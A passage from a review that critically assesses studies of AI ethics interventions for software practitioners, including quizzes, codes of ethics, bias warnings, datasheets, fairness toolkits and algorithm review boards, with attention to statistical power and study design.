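*Raising AI Ethics Awareness through an AI Ethics Quiz for Software Practitioners* (Panta, Hoda and McIntosh, 2024) describes an online quiz given to 29 employees of an Australian IT company. The quiz presents four hypothetical situations and asks 13 questions, each with four answers that range from "least desirable" to "ideal". Participants heard a 20-minute talk on AI ethics, filled in a questionnaire, took the quiz, discussed the answers together and filled in a second questionnaire.

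Before the quiz, 72 percent agreed that they were aware of AI ethics. Afterwards, 93 percent agreed that the quiz had improved their awareness. Panta and colleagues subtract the first figure from the second and report that awareness rose by 21 percentage points. Because the two figures answer different questions, the difference between them doesn't measure a change in awareness. The reported 59-point rise in confidence has the same problem.

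Participants scored an average of 46 out of 52 on the quiz, but random guessing would average 32.5 because even the worst answer earns one point. The participants had also just heard a talk on the subject, and there was no comparison group. One of the researchers led a team at the company and recruited colleagues, though the answers were anonymous. The study is decent evidence that people enjoyed the quiz and felt it helped them, but it doesn't show how much they learned.

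Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, did a more careful study of short classes within computing courses at Northeastern University. Two philosophers taught one or two 100-minute sessions that drew on value sensitive design. In one exercise, students worked out whom a self-driving car would affect and how those people's interests might conflict. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and asked students the same questions before and after the classes. 189 students gave usable answers.

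On a five-point scale, students' average agreement that technology design involves values at many points rose from 3.87 to 4.21. Their agreement that any legal design choice is morally permissible fell from 1.80 to 1.61. Agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice rose only from 4.57 to 4.65, partly because 64 percent of students had already given the strongest possible answer. Their attitude toward working with experts from other fields didn't clearly change.

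As a check, the researchers asked students whether they had been sure, before they enrolled, that they wanted to study computing. The classes couldn't have affected this, but the average answer rose from 3.63 to 3.71. That is as large as the rise for moral implications, so students may simply have given slightly higher answers the second time. The two larger shifts were still statistically significant after Kopec and colleagues allowed for this.

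Students also agreed that the classes had made them better at noticing ethical issues. They tended to disagree that the classes had improved their programming, which suggests they weren't just trying to please their teachers. But again there was no comparison group, and students answered the second survey soon after the classes. Their views may be quite different after a few years of working to business targets.

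### A code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a randomised experiment on whether a code of ethics changes what people say they would do. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted its first code for software development in 1972 and updated it in 2018. The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

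Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the ACM code was central to the company's culture, showed them a brief version and linked to the full text. They told everyone else only that the company had strong ethical standards. Participants then read 11 short cases on topics such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. For each case, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven cases came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum. The other four came from an earlier study of business students, which had also found that a code had no effect.

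McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between participants who had seen the code of ethics and those who hadn't in any of the 11 cases, for students or professionals. One case asked whether to take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at work. About 84 percent of the professionals in both groups chose to stay, so there was little room for improvement. Another case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to build software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't seen it.

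### What the experiment could have missed

A study can fail to find an effect because there isn't one or because the study is too small. Researchers plan for the second possibility by calculating statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. They commonly aim for 80 percent.

Researchers often express the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. When a study compares two averages, the smallest effect it has 80 percent power to detect is about 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and 0.84, from the 80 percent power.

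With two equal groups of 84, the ACM experiment could have reliably detected effects of 0.43 or more. The actual groups of 78 and 90 barely change that minimum, but the researchers tested students and professionals separately, which raises it considerably. The last column of the table shows what each effect would mean if half of the people without the code chose the more ethical action.

| Comparison | Saw the code | Didn't see it | Smallest effect with 80% power | Equivalent rise |
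|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 78 | 90 | 0.43 | 50% to 71% |
| Professionals only | 49 | 56 | 0.55 | 50% to 76% |
| Students only | 29 | 34 | 0.71 | 50% to 83% |

These figures are approximate because the researchers used a test that ranks answers instead of averaging them. They also make the study look stronger than it was, because the researchers ran 11 tests and so had to use a stricter significance threshold.

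If the code had raised the share of professionals who chose the ethical action from 50 to 60 percent, that would have been a worthwhile gain from a page of text, but the experiment would have had less than a one in five chance of detecting it. In one case about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals who had seen the code chose a particular action, compared with 50 percent of the others. This could be a real effect, but it could also be chance, because 22 comparisons are likely to produce one or two large gaps even if the code has no effect. Combining each person's 11 answers into a single score would have given the researchers a better chance of finding a small but consistent shift.

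The experiment also compared a code with a general statement about ethical standards, so it couldn't show whether both made people a little more careful. Nor could it show whether a code helps someone in an argument, because participants answered a questionnaire about a fictional company, with no manager pressuring them. The engineer whose manager threatened to fire him over flood insurance might have liked to point to a rule that his profession had agreed on.

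The experiment is therefore good evidence that briefly showing developers a code of ethics doesn't greatly change what they say they would do, but it does little to show that codes are useless.

In an unplanned result, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the cases had agreed to build the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers how their decisions resemble famous scandals may help. But the study didn't randomly assign students to hear about Volkswagen, and those who followed the news may already have cared more about ethics. Some may also have seen the resemblance and guessed which answer looked bad. A fair test would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants about the scandal. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) similarly proposes "sticky stories" for reaching practitioners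 who don't see responsible AI as their concern.

### A warning while people build a model

Researchers can learn more by having people build something. Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) asked non-experts to build a model that predicts whether a mortgage application will succeed, in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*. Participants used a simple website and 10,000 real American loan records. They ticked the information the model should use, such as income or loan size, chose one of three model types and pressed a button to train it. They had ten minutes (five, according to another passage) to make the model perform as well as possible.

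Half of the participants saw only scores for the model's performance. The other half also saw a warning that these fields could introduce bias if they ticked race, gender or ethnicity, but they could ignore the warning. After the model was trained, this second half also saw a chart comparing its results for different groups.

The experiment measured actual decisions, although they affected no real mortgages. People who saw only the performance scores used an average of 2.35 of the three sensitive attributes, compared with 1.12 for those who got the warning and chart. The largest gap between groups in the resulting models, by the equal opportunity measure, averaged 14 percentage points without the warning and chart and 5 points with them.

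That is a big improvement for one sentence and a simple chart, and participants achieved it while trying to maximise performance. But the result may overstate the true effect. The researchers recruited 48 people and excluded 14 for failing attention checks or not following instructions, which left 17 in each group. A study that small has 80 percent power only for effects of about one standard deviation or more. If the true effect is smaller, the study will usually reach significance only when chance exaggerates the effect.

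The small sample also leaves open whether the warning and chart made the website harder to use. Ease-of-use ratings were 68 out of 100 with them and 72 without. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a real drop of that size. Li and Toxtli-Hernández also don't report whether the fairer models were less accurate, which a lender would want to know.

People who saw the warning and chart rated their own models as slightly less acceptable for real lending, although the models were fairer. This difference could also be due to chance. The researchers think seeing the disparities may have made people more cautious. They cite earlier evidence that drawing attention to bias can lower trust, including a 209-person experiment, *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023). People in that experiment chose between a fair and a biased model, and some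 saw a warning above the wrong one, which helps show whether people look at the evidence or just obey the warning. The mortgage experiment had no such condition, so some participants may have unticked race simply because they thought they were expected to.

### Why removing race or sex may not make a model fair

The warning gives people a reason to remove sensitive attributes, while the chart lets them check whether the model treats groups differently. Everyone in the second group got both, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

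This matters because a model can often infer a missing attribute from other information. Removing an attribute can also hurt the group that the removal was meant to protect. Suppose a lender has records of 100 men and 100 women who took a recent break from work, and 70 of the men and 90 of the women repaid their loans, perhaps because more of the women had taken parental leave and returned to a steady job. A model without data on applicants' sex will give everyone with a recent break an 80 percent chance of repaying. If the lender requires 85 percent, it will reject them all, including the women, who as a group meet its standard.

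In *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms* (Klein, 2020), the Stanford researcher Sharad Goel similarly argues that designing a model to satisfy popular definitions of fairness, including the one that forbids models to use such attributes, can leave both minority and majority groups worse off. He recommends separating the prediction from the decision, and says fairer systems may need more information about people, which can make them slower and more expensive to develop. A lender may not be able to follow this advice fully, because the law can restrict its use of data on race or sex.

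The smaller gap is therefore better evidence than the number of attributes people removed, but it relies on lenders' decisions, because the mortgage records don't show whether people would have repaid. The equal opportunity gap in this experiment compares, across groups, how often the model approves applicants whom real lenders had approved. If those lenders unfairly rejected many Black applicants, a model could reject the same people and still show no gap.

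### Better data, reminders and guidance

A much larger experiment gives less reason to rely on warnings. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned different data and advice to about 400 machine learning engineers. Most were taking an intensive university course and did the task as graded homework, while 60 were freelancers. Many of the course participants were close to professionals, since more than half had graduated and 31 percent had worked as software engineers for a well-known company.

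Each engineer had to write a program that predicts adults' maths scores from details like those on a job application. The researchers tested each program on 20,000 new people whose scores they knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions. This let them measure each program precisely, but the experiment still compared only about 400 engineers. The researchers also had the programs assess pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

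Three of the four groups received skewed data. According to the experiment's advance plan, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), they got a "dataset of convenience" full of people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. A program trained on such data will tend to underestimate women's scores. A lender that has repayment data only on its past borrowers has a similar problem.

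| Group | Training data | Advice | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed | None | Baseline for comparison |
| Better data | Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Reminder | Skewed | A note that the data might be biased | More accurate, but mostly not through less bias |
| Guidance | Skewed | The note and a plain-language paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias if engineers understood the paper, but most didn't follow it |

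Cowgill and colleagues conclude that skewed training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Representative data therefore improved the product's behaviour without engineers needing to notice any bias.

Engineers with better data also spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to incentives. The researchers had randomly varied how accurate the students' programs had to be to pass and how much extra credit they could earn. The likely reason for both effects is that an hour's work improves a program more when the data are good. An engineer with skewed data can spend an evening refining a pattern that doesn't hold for the people in the test.

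About a third of the benefit of better data came through this extra effort and responsiveness from the engineers. That share is probably less certain than the overall benefit, because calculating it requires assumptions about how much the extra work achieved. Still, it suggests that a company may get little from offering bonuses for fair models if it won't pay for good data.

The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors vary less. Suppose four women each have a true score of 250. One program predicts 220, 260, 220 and 260, and another predicts 235, 245, 235 and 245. The second is more accurate, but both underestimate the women by ten points on average. The reminder mostly produced improvements of this kind, which are useful but don't correct the average underestimate, as a warning about bias is meant to do.

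This seems to conflict with the mortgage experiment, but the two aids were quite different. Unticking a box takes a second, and a chart shows whether it worked. An engineer who learns only that the data might be biased still has to find the bias and work out how to correct it.

Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those who received it didn't follow its advice and ended up with worse programs than engineers who had received only the reminder. The engineers who understood it may have been more skilled to begin with, so a clearer paper might not have helped the others. A company might do better to have a specialist correct the data than to send instructions to many engineers.

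The researchers also compared engineers with one another and found no evidence that women, minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's, because more of the errors cancelled out. This supports mixed teams even if women's programs are no less biased than men's.

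Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of their results may be specific to this setting. Their summary of the experiment gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a manager couldn't use it to decide how much to spend on better data. The task was also unusually favourable to fairness, because the researchers tested the programs on a representative population and rewarded accuracy, so an engineer who underestimated women would lose marks. At Amazon, by contrast, accidental subscribers improved the number that managers cared about, and better data wouldn't have removed that incentive.

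### Testing an aid inside a company

None of these studies measured harm to users. The models were not used in real mortgage or employment decisions, and no participant had to persuade a product manager to delay a launch. It is therefore unknown how much of the improvement in either model-building experiment would carry over to an ordinary product team.

*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) calls for research on whether developers notice fewer ethical issues when they work with AI coding agents, and on when an agent should ask the developer to decide. A company could test this by randomly giving half of its developers an agent that asks whether a consent box should start ticked, and the other half an agent that makes the choice without asking. It could then compare the pages that reach customers and how many people later say they never meant to subscribe.

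The company would need about 390 developers in each group to have 80 percent power to detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share who leave the box empty. It would need more if it assigned whole teams to one agent or the other, which might be wise because colleagues copy each other's code. Only large companies employ that many developers, but those companies also tend to have the most users and plenty of experience with A/B tests.

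## How teams use the design methods and what evaluations found

In the experiments on codes and warnings, researchers chose the aid and gave it to people who hadn't asked for it. More practitioners now use such aids in their own work. Deng and colleagues report that before 2022, researchers seeking practitioners' opinions of a fairness toolkit often had to introduce it first, and many participants had never heard of one. In studies published since 2023, many participants already used these tools and had adapted them to their own products.

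Several kinds of design method have spread among product teams. Practitioners test AI products for fairness with toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360. One study found that this testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn the toolkits. In another, data scientists and product managers rewrote fairness checklist items to suit their teams' routines. Some practitioners said Google's People + AI Guidebook, which advises teams on designing AI products, had shown them risks to customers that they had overlooked. Model cards and datasheets have also become more common. A 2024 study found companies turning voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits.

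None of this shows what share of teams use a method. Researchers studying how people use toolkits tend to recruit people who use them, so part of the rise may come from a change in whom they interview. The rise is also specific to AI work, and designers seem less familiar with the methods meant for them. None of the eleven Danish consultancy practitioners in Dindler and colleagues' study used one, and Gray, Obi and colleagues write that practitioners generally don't know the available tools well (*Building an Ethics-Focused Action Plan*, 2024).

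### Misread results and box-ticking

Some practitioners misunderstand the results of explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a model's output, often in a chart. Suppose the lender's model favours applicants whose income is missing, and the chart has a long bar for "income missing". A careful data scientist would suspect a fault in the records. Perhaps staff used to leave the income field blank for existing customers they already trusted. A less careful one might decide that rich people don't like to state their income, and not investigate further.

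Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed this kind of mistake in 2020, when data scientists put too much trust in charts they didn't fully understand and some explained away model behaviour that should have made them suspicious. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in several studies from 2023 to 2025, so wider use of these tools hasn't eliminated it. The mistake is easy to make because a chart like this can accurately describe a bad model.

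Fairness toolkits have a similar problem. Practitioners in studies from 2021 to 2025 didn't understand the difference between disparate impact, which compares groups' approval rates, and equal opportunity. These two measures gave conflicting results for the lender's model. This confusion helps explain why many practitioners in a 2023 study by Agathe Balayn and colleagues ran every metric and relied on the flattering ones. Running every metric is harmless only if the team reports all the results and can say which ones matter for a loan.

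The toolkits' makers are partly to blame, because many early toolkits came with little explanation of their metrics. Several researchers want the makers of future tools to explain what each metric measures and when it is appropriate. That would probably help some people, although in an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, most of the engineers who received a plain-language paper on biased data didn't follow its advice.

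People who fill in forms only for compliance also misuse the method, though they may understand it well. Practitioners in several studies feared that a lack of time was turning their companies' processes into a "check-the-box" exercise. Teams followed different documentation standards, nobody was clearly responsible for the documents, and models changed faster than anyone could describe them. The lender, for example, might have an excellent model card for a version it no longer uses.

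Documentation can also miss the ethical questions. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer the questions from a datasheet. According to Deng and colleagues' summary, the practitioners' usual documentation was piecemeal and had little connection to goals such as fairness.

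A form that someone fills in grudgingly can still be useful. If it accurately records that the loan data leave out rejected applicants, a new colleague can act on that. The form does more harm when managers treat its existence as evidence that someone has dealt with the problem.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd ran a randomised experiment to test whether a datasheet helps the people who read it. The 23 participants worked with machine learning or were learning to. Eight were students, and the group averaged three and a half years' experience. Each participant received a $40 gift card for an hour-long session on their own computer.

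Participants imagined that a chain of jewellery shops wanted a system to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot "suspicious behavior". They received 171 photos of faces and had about 25 minutes to plan, while thinking aloud, whether and how to use them. Boyd had deliberately chosen the photos so that about 71 percent showed men and 89 percent showed people who appeared to be white. A system trained on them may make more mistakes with women and people who don't appear to be white, and a mistake could lead a shop to accuse an innocent customer of theft.

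Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. Boyd then interviewed everyone, starting with neutral questions about their plans and only later asking directly about ethical or legal issues. This let her distinguish people who noticed a problem on their own from people who thought of one only when asked.

| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
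|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one person who never raised an issue had been given the datasheet but hadn't read it.

Boyd concludes that datasheets help engineers notice ethical issues, and the results point that way, but the numbers are small. Eleven participants raised an issue unprompted, seven of them in the datasheet group. At the other group's rate, about four people in the datasheet group would have done so, so the apparent effect is three people. Even if datasheets made no difference, random assignment would put at least seven of the eleven in the datasheet group about 15 percent of the time.

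The datasheet also contained some strong hints. According to it, the photos came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and the people pictured hadn't necessarily agreed to publication. Someone who hadn't noticed these problems might leave them out of a real datasheet. Still, only four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. The other three did so while looking at the photos or the task description, and some of them might have noticed a problem anyway.

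In the recordings, one participant spent more than nine minutes working through the ethical details, longer than anyone else, mostly with the datasheet open. It prompted questions such as whether software had selected the photos, which could have left out faces that are hard for software to recognise. But the participant was also somewhat reassured that a datasheet existed at all, since perhaps "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". The participant kept checking anyway, but a busier reader might have been reassured enough to stop.

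People who noticed a problem also didn't all reach the same judgment. One participant with a datasheet thought it worse for the system to miss a thief than to flag an innocent customer. Another wanted to know how badly a mistake could hurt someone before deciding whether to use a model at all. Nobody in the experiment built the system, so the results are evidence only about awareness and early plans.

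Boyd's study also didn't test whether writing a datasheet makes people collect data more carefully, as Gebru and colleagues hoped, because Boyd wrote the datasheet herself. To test this, a researcher would have to ask some teams to write datasheets and compare the quality of their data with that of other teams.

### Suggestions during prototyping

A datasheet helps only people who open it. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that shows people the possible harms of an AI application while they build it. Many people now start by writing a prompt, the instructions that a language model follows, and the tool runs alongside the website where they write it.

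In the researchers' example, someone is writing a prompt for an English-to-French translator. An alert symbol warns that the application could carry risks. Clicking it opens a sidebar that shows news articles relevant to the prompt and lists possible uses and harms generated by a language model. The person can then open a larger workspace to explore who might use the translator, who else it could affect and how it could hurt them. The language model can also help the person assess each harm.

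Deng and colleagues report that researchers designed Farsight with ten AI practitioners from industry to suit the early stages of their work. This is a sensible response to a common complaint. More than 100 of the 161 papers in the review describe methods as too general for actual AI development, and only 19 propose something for a particular application, field or stage of work. But the experience of people who helped design a tool isn't evidence of how well it works for people who didn't ask for it.

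The timing is an advantage because people can act on a suggestion in seconds, as with the warning in the mortgage experiment. For example, they can tell the translation application to mark medical terms when its translation is uncertain. Other harms can't be fixed this way. If the tool suggests that the application could put human translators out of work, the person using the tool may agree but have nothing to change.

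The language model's list could also discourage developers from thinking of other harms. A developer who sees eight plausible harms may assume the list is complete, even though it may omit one that only a nurse or a court interpreter would think of. Researchers could test whether Farsight teaches people anything by asking its users to list the harms of a new application without the tool, then comparing their lists with those of people who never used it. They would learn more by also comparing the finished applications.

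### Students, ethical theories and product plans

IEEE 7000, the standard for value-based engineering, tells teams to look for values by asking questions from three ethical theories. Companies normally plan a product with a roadmap, which sets out the technologies they expect to become important and when to build them in. In Bednar's dissertation, students analysed a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear and a telemedicine platform, and Bednar compared the values they identified using the theories with those in an ordinary roadmap. The students ended by deciding whether to invest in each product, and Bednar also examined how the theories and values affected their overall opinion of it.

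The two might differ for the teddy bear, for example. A roadmap for it might list better speech recognition and longer battery life. These are values of a sort, since parents want a toy that works. Someone who asks how years of use would affect a child's character might instead worry that the child will get used to a friend that never disagrees.

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) say their earlier research showed that using the theories together is a "fruitful way" to give the search for values an ethical basis. They present this as an answer to critics who say other value-focused methods lack an ethical framework. Spiekermann helped create the approach she was evaluating.

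The comparison is useful because it tests an ethics method against what companies already do, which few evaluations do. But almost any extra questions will probably produce more ideas. A fairer test would give the roadmap planners as much time and as many questions, perhaps about customers' complaints or how the product might break. The participants were also students deciding about imaginary investments, and a manager who had promised the teddy bear to shops by Christmas might identify the same values but still launch it.

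### Practitioners who built their own plans

Gray and colleagues had people assemble their own methods instead of testing a finished one. They held six three-hour online workshops, three with practitioners (13 in total) and three with students (also 13 in total). The practitioners included designers, product managers, data scientists and software engineers. All the students had done internships or other work in industry.

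The researchers had split seven existing methods into 73 "building blocks". One method was the Ethical Contract, a worksheet on which a design team and its stakeholders agree on ethical objectives, divide up responsibilities and sign their names. The objectives and the signatures became separate blocks, so a participant could use the signatures without the rest of the worksheet.

Participants first described an ethical dilemma, in the loose sense of the term, from their own work. They spent ten minutes choosing blocks in a virtual shop and half an hour combining them into an action plan. Then they met a new partner, tried the plan on a different situation and revised it.

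One UX researcher worried that fast, easy processes were leading people to take out insurance before they understood what they were agreeing to. The resulting plan was to hold brainstorming sessions with designers and product managers and connect their ideas to values the company already professed. This is close to what Wong calls soft resistance. The plan drew on details of the company that a general-purpose worksheet could hardly have included.

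Other participants moved away from the problem they had brought. A student who wanted to make advertisements that didn't manipulate people found the goal too abstract and instead produced a plan for resolving conflicts within design teams. A software engineer treated slow bug fixing as the ethical issue and planned a more efficient process. Both plans could be useful at work, but the first didn't address manipulation, and Gray and colleagues suggest the second strayed from what people usually mean by ethics.

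People in UX and product management found it easier to make a workable plan than people in technical roles, possibly because their jobs already involve persuading colleagues. With so few people in each role, the difference could also be chance. Years of experience didn't seem to predict who would make a workable plan. Many participants felt overwhelmed by the number of blocks and the lack of a model for a finished plan.

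Many participants also said they had gone from feeling hopeless to seeing changes they could make. This matters because unresolved concerns can make people miserable. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers didn't examine whether anyone used a plan at work or measure any later product. Gray and colleagues warn that a weak plan could give a team a false sense of security, and they propose following future workshop participants for weeks or months.

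### Usable or effective

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. They found 243 tools in late 2022, removed those that didn't fit their definition, and chose the 27 for variety. Ten were software toolkits, six were documents such as model cards, and five were workshop guides. For seven of the 27 tools, they found no evidence that anyone used them.

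Berman and colleagues distinguish a tool's usability, which is how easily people can use it, from its effectiveness, which is whether using it causes the change its makers wanted. For example, a datasheet is usable if a data scientist can fill it in without help, and effective if fewer people misuse the dataset as a result. Most of the evaluations were about usability. Typically, a few people tried the tool in a research setting and talked about it.

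Those studies are necessary, because a tool that nobody can use won't change anything. Researchers can also do them in an afternoon, while measuring effectiveness may take a year and require a company's cooperation. But a company choosing between two checklists will mostly find evidence about which one people liked.

The evaluations also tended to test whether a tool fitted the way people already worked, although many of these tools exist to change that. And they mostly studied individuals. A data scientist alone in a research session can use a toolkit to find that the lender's model fails the four-fifths rule, and the session will count as a success. At the lender, she would then have to tell a product manager who has promised to launch on Monday, and the session doesn't test that step.

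The researchers picked the tools for variety, so the results don't give an exact rate for the whole field. Their search also ended before some better evaluations appeared, such as the 2026 mortgage experiment.

Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education and medicine, where researchers have long tested changes in schools and hospitals. The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse, for example, reviews the evidence for new curricula and teaching methods. One objection is that software teams change their tools and routines so often that an experiment may be out of date before it ends. Berman and colleagues answer that researchers study schools despite strikes, new policies and pupils who change classes. A harder problem is that people disagree about how to measure fairness, whereas schools have exam results.

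A company that can't assign teams at random can still estimate a method's effect by comparing changes over time. Suppose the lender gives a checklist to some of its teams in January and to the rest in July. By June, the share of releases with a serious fairness complaint has fallen from 40 to 25 percent in the first group and from 38 to 30 percent in the second. The first group improved by 15 percentage points, but the second improved by eight without the checklist, so the best estimate of the checklist's effect is seven points. This assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the checklist, which is probably false if the lender gave it first to its keenest teams.

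### What toolkits leave out

Even a perfect evaluation would only test a tool against the goals its makers chose. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) argue that many makers chose goals that were too narrow. They analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them produced by technology companies. They count software, cards, worksheets and checklists as toolkits, and their sample includes Fairlearn, model cards and consequence scanning.

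Many of the toolkits' makers describe fairness as a social problem as well as a technical one, but most of the tasks in their toolkits are technical ones for data scientists and developers, such as running statistical tests at a particular stage of building a model. One toolkit rates a model as fair if it passes all of the toolkit's metrics, so the lender's team could get that rating without speaking to any applicants.

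Many toolkit makers also tell teams to involve the people a system affects, but few explain how to find them or how much influence they should have. One toolkit for governments recommends engaging communities in a "power-aware" way but includes no specific methods for doing so.

Critics complain mainly about how the methods deal with power inside companies. The design company IDEO tells users of its AI ethics cards that anyone on a team should feel able to raise a "Pause flag" when a feature doesn't seem human-centred. Amazon's designers raised similar objections for years, but the executives who ran Prime decided not to pause. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, included resources for workplace organising.

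Wong and colleagues also worry that toolkits influence what people regard as an ethical problem. A toolkit that works for every company has to leave out most of what is specific to each one, and practitioners may not take a concern seriously if their toolkit doesn't cover it. For example, someone at a payday lender could use a fairness toolkit to make sure that the company offers its loans equally to all groups, but the toolkit's metrics would not help an engineer who objected to payday lending itself.

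One reply is that toolkits help people with little power the most. The practitioners who helped design the AI Fairness Checklist wanted it partly for this reason. For example, a junior designer who wouldn't dare tell a meeting that the consent box is wrong could say that the team has reached the item on consent and ask what to write.

Wong and colleagues accept part of this reply. They note that a toolkit can gain legitimacy by referring to laws, human rights or business risks that a company already takes seriously, and that this can give ethics work access to procedures and resources it would otherwise lack. They don't want to abandon toolkits, but they think the language of business risk can push aside concerns that threaten profits, which are often the ones that people with little power most need help to raise.

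Both sides could be right if a checklist, like the standards in the research on license to critique, makes some concerns easier to raise and others harder. That trade-off is worthwhile for the consent box, but it may hurt the engineer at the payday lender, because colleagues could tell him that the product had already passed its ethics check.

Neither side has much evidence from teams at work. The critics studied what toolkits' makers wrote, but practitioners may use a toolkit in ways its makers never described. The best support for the reply comes from practitioners who said what they hoped a checklist would do. A researcher could test both claims by recording every concern that junior staff raise before and after a team adopts a checklist, whether or not the checklist covers it, and what happens to each one.

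The critics have practical experience of making these tools. Michael Madaio, for example, co-wrote both the toolkit critique and the scoping study, and also worked on Farsight and the AI Fairness Checklist. He and his co-authors recommend that toolkits support non-technical work, help teams involve people from other backgrounds and treat ethics as collective action. A toolkit might help practitioners make a joint case to their leaders for more time. It could also include a field for naming who must answer an objection before launch, but only the company can give that person the authority to stop the launch.

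## Review boards, release decisions and legal duties

Suppose an analyst at the lender finds, a week before launch, that the loan model rejects most self-employed applicants, including many who would repay. Her authority largely determines what happens next.

If a reviewer can only advise, the product manager can launch without replying to her report. If the company requires a written answer, he can still launch, but he has to explain his decision under his own name. He may find while writing that he has no good reason, and his managers can later check what he knew. If the reviewer can withhold approval, the launch waits until he fixes the model or persuades someone senior to overrule her.

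An ethics-focused method can change a product even when nobody has to act on its result. Advice often works when the fix is easy and nobody has a reason to resist it. The engineer who reported an error in crane safety simulations, for example, needed no special authority, because his colleagues wanted to know. Authority matters more in cases like Amazon's, where the designers had good evidence but the executives who controlled the pages would have lost subscribers by acting on it.

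The power to stop a launch has drawbacks too. Colleagues may blame a reviewer for approving a harmful product but not for blocking a useful one, which could make her too cautious. Teams may also tell her less if they expect her to delay their work. Requiring a written answer seems a good compromise for harms that a company can notice and undo quickly. It protects much less against serious or lasting harm, which is one reason OpenAI's promise to block launches over a model's behaviour was significant.

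### From trigger to override

A review at the lender might work like this:

1. The team registers the model when it starts planning. A company rule triggers a review of anything that affects access to credit.
2. A small group sorts projects by risk. A model that predicts how much printer paper to order gets approval at once, but the loan model gets a full review.
3. The team submits an impact assessment and, once it has a prototype, test results for different groups.
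4. A statistician, a lawyer and someone who deals with applicants read the documents separately, then meet to discuss their concerns.
5. The reviewers approve the model, approve it with conditions or send it back. Each condition has an owner and a deadline.
6. The product manager can appeal to a named executive, who can overrule the reviewers but has to give written reasons.
7. After launch, the team reports how the model treats applicants, and the reviewers can reopen the case.

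The review process is most vulnerable when someone decides whether a review is needed and when someone appeals the result. If teams decide for themselves whether to ask for a review, the reviewers will never see a problem that a team hasn't noticed. Reviewers with the formal power to stop a launch may also be unable to use it in practice if the executive who hears appeals has promised investors a launch date.

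### Algorithm review boards

Some organisations give this work to a committee. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people between July and September 2023. The interviewees worked with AI or data science in companies, universities, government and nonprofits. Eight described a board that reviewed algorithms, though none of these boards was called an "algorithm review board".

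| Sector | What the board reviews | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects according to risk | Gives advice only |
| Technology | Documentation | Gives advice only |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | Co-chairs decide |
| Health | Projects whose developers ask | Gives advice only |
| Finance (two boards) | Everything, according to risk | Consensus |

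Five of the boards could decide whether an algorithm went ahead, and all five were in health or finance. Organisations in these sectors were already used to regulators and formal risk checks, so a board that could reject an algorithm was less new to them. But the table includes only one technology company, and the researchers recruited some participants at a conference on fairness and accountability, so other boards may be quite different.

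A review board's voting rule can matter as much as its power to decide. If only the privacy specialist understands a problem, the other members can outvote her under majority rule. If approval must be unanimous, she can presumably block the project alone. This protects against harms the others overlook, but it also gives a stubborn or mistaken member a lot of power.

Review times varied widely. An interviewee in finance said low-risk models could be approved almost instantly, while complex ones took two weeks to a month. In one health organisation, approving a tool used with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. That may be reasonable for software that influences treatment, but few teams would accept it for a lower-risk product such as a checkout page.

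Five of the boards relied on volunteers. One interviewee said it was hard to get timely contributions from them because their main jobs came first. Four organisations, three of which also had a board, gave one person the authority to approve algorithms. This made decisions faster and responsibility clearer, but interviewees worried about the approver's workload, conflicts of interest and gaps in knowledge, and about what would happen when the approver left.

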